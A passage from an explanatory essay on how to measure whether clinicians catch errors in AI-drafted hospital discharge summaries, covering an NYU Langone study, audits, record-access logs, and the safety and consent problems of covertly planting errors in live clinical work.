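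Residents may have edited the AI drafts less because less was missing, not because they checked them less. They deleted about as many characters from the AI drafts (396 on average) as from the physicians' summaries (422), but added far fewer (197 compared with 359), and the attending physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete.

The extra errors also have more than one possible explanation. The paper presents them as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors, and its lead author, William Small, warned of automation bias in comments to Becker's Hospital Review. However, the residents didn't know which drafts came from the AI, so conscious deference to a machine can't easily explain the result, though fluent prose might have made them less careful. The AI drafts may also have contained more errors before editing. Nobody counted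 those errors, so the detection rate is unknown for both kinds of draft. The software was a 2023 system built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it summarized summaries of earlier notes, which often put events in the wrong order.

In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) add that the time limit and the residents' unfamiliarity with the patients may have kept them from detecting subtle errors. The residents might have done better with patients they knew, but worse if they also had several other discharges to finish.

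NYU Langone has since added links from each fact in a draft to the original note. It also plans a randomized trial comparing note quality and time between clinicians with and without the tool. A trial like this could measure vigilance in practice if someone also checked the signed notes for errors.

### Ways to measure the gap

The available methods trade realism against knowledge of where the errors are.

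| Method | What becomes more realistic | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Long, mostly clean sessions | Error rate, boredom and some habit | Readers still know that it is a study |
| Interruptions and time limits | Pressure on the reader | Readers still don't know the patients |
| Audits of signed notes | Everything about the review | Natural errors are few, and experts disagree about them |
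| Record-access logs | Everything about the review | An open document may go unread |
| Covert seeding in live work | Everything, at first | Clinicians may change their habits once they learn of it |

Studies with long sessions should separate the effects of rare errors from those of fatigue. AuntMinnieEurope's *radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes a study whose researchers couldn't tell whether a late decline would also occur in clinical work or came from readers adapting to the test. Spreading 40 summaries over several weeks would reduce fatigue and give habits time to form. Half of the readers should be shown a given error in the first week and the other half in the last, so that harder errors at the end can't cause a decline.

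Researchers can study time pressure by giving each reader generous time limits in some blocks and tight limits in others, assigned at random. Measuring the effect separately for flagged and unflagged errors is useful. If tight limits lower detection of unflagged errors by 20 percentage points and of flagged errors by 5, a study with only generous limits would miss much of the risk. Researchers can test interruptions the same way.

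An audit of signed notes gives a detection rate for natural errors without planting any. Clinicians compare each saved draft with the source record, list its errors and check which ones remain in the signed version. But to find 100 serious errors at the UC Davis rate, three clinicians would have to check about 1,900 notes, which would take about 3,800 hours in total at the pace of the VeriFact labeling. AI models can screen the drafts first, but they may miss the same errors as the flagging software, which are the ones that matter most.

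An audit can also account for software's tendency to flag the easier errors. The hospital runs the flagging software on every draft but displays the flags to only half of the clinicians, chosen at random. Auditors then look at the natural errors that the software missed and compare the share that each group removed. These errors should be about equally hard in both groups, because the same software missed them. If clinicians who saw flags removed 30% of these errors and clinicians who saw none removed 45%, highlighting has lowered d_u in live work. Auditors shouldn't know which group a note came from, and they need a quick way to alert the treating team to any dangerous error they find.

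Record-access logs are much cheaper, and they give direct evidence of whether review happens. If clinicians opened the echocardiogram report in 60% of laboratory reviews but only 10% of reviews at work, that would be a warning sign. Some of the clinicians at work may have read the report the day before, however, so researchers should count openings during the whole hospital stay. Logs can also show whether clinicians consult the record less after three months with the tool than in their first week. Subramanian and Rosner call for long-term monitoring of such complacency.

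### Planting errors in live work

Airport security has a precedent for covert seeding. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then reveals that the weapon was artificial when the screener responds. A supervisor can see how often each screener catches the inserted weapons.

Planted threats can also change how screeners search. CREST's *What improves people’s ability to detect rare targets*, a guide from a British center for security research, suggests that short bursts of projected threat images can help, but warns that the images may not yet look real enough to make screeners believe that threats are common. Of the remedies that *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Reducing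 the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets particularly stubborn. A hospital should therefore plant errors rarely if it wants to measure ordinary vigilance. To raise vigilance, it might try bursts of planted errors and watch for unnecessary corrections.

A study that seeds errors rarely can still collect enough data. If 40 clinicians each sign ten summaries a week and one summary in 100 contains a planted error, the hospital collects four readings of summaries with planted errors a week. At that rate, it would take about 20 months to collect the 340 readings needed to compare how often clinicians catch unflagged errors with and without highlighting, before any allowance for differences between readers.

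Patient safety is harder to protect when planting errors in clinical summaries than when planting test cases in mammography. Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious names, birth dates and identification numbers, and blocked them from any official interpretation, so no patient's care depended on the reading. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report was told that the case was a test. A ward doctor who knows every patient there would notice an invented one, but invented patients might work for staff who review documents about people they have never met.

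Otherwise, the planted error has to go into a real patient's draft, and the hospital has to remove it before the signature takes effect. When the clinician presses "sign", the software could hold the document, restore the correct sentence, show the clinician the change and ask for a new signature. It shouldn't restore the sentence silently, because the clinician would then be signing text they hadn't seen. But each notice reveals that errors are being planted, so the test can't stay as well hidden as it did in the Boston clinic.

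A seeded error can also cause harm before it is removed at signature. A clinician might read the false dose in the draft and order it, repeat it to a colleague, or paste it into another note. The hospital can reduce this risk by hiding seeded drafts from other staff and patients, disabling copying, setting an automatic expiry time, and giving an independent safety officer the power to stop the test. It should also exclude any error that could cause harm within minutes. These limits leave mostly low-risk errors, such as a wrong date for an old scan, which clinicians may reasonably check less carefully than a dose. Live seeding is therefore least suitable for testing whether clinicians catch dangerous errors, which is what hospitals most need to know.

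Consent involves both clinicians and patients. Clinicians can agree in advance to occasional undisclosed tests over the coming year, as the radiologists did, and should be free to refuse without their manager knowing. Patients are involved because their records would contain a deliberate falsehood, even if only for an hour. An ethics committee might accept a general notice to patients for harmless errors in hidden drafts, but asking each patient's permission is safer.

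A clinician who catches a planted error may conclude that the tool is unreliable, report a fault or warn colleagues, so the software should explain the test as soon as the clinician corrects the sentence. Repeated tests could also make clinicians suspicious of their own hospital's records, and a doctor who wonders whether an allergy entry is real may hesitate in an emergency. Hospitals should therefore never plant errors in the source record. A hospital that can't guarantee this, or that planted errors will be removed before signature, should instead randomize the display of flags and audit natural errors.
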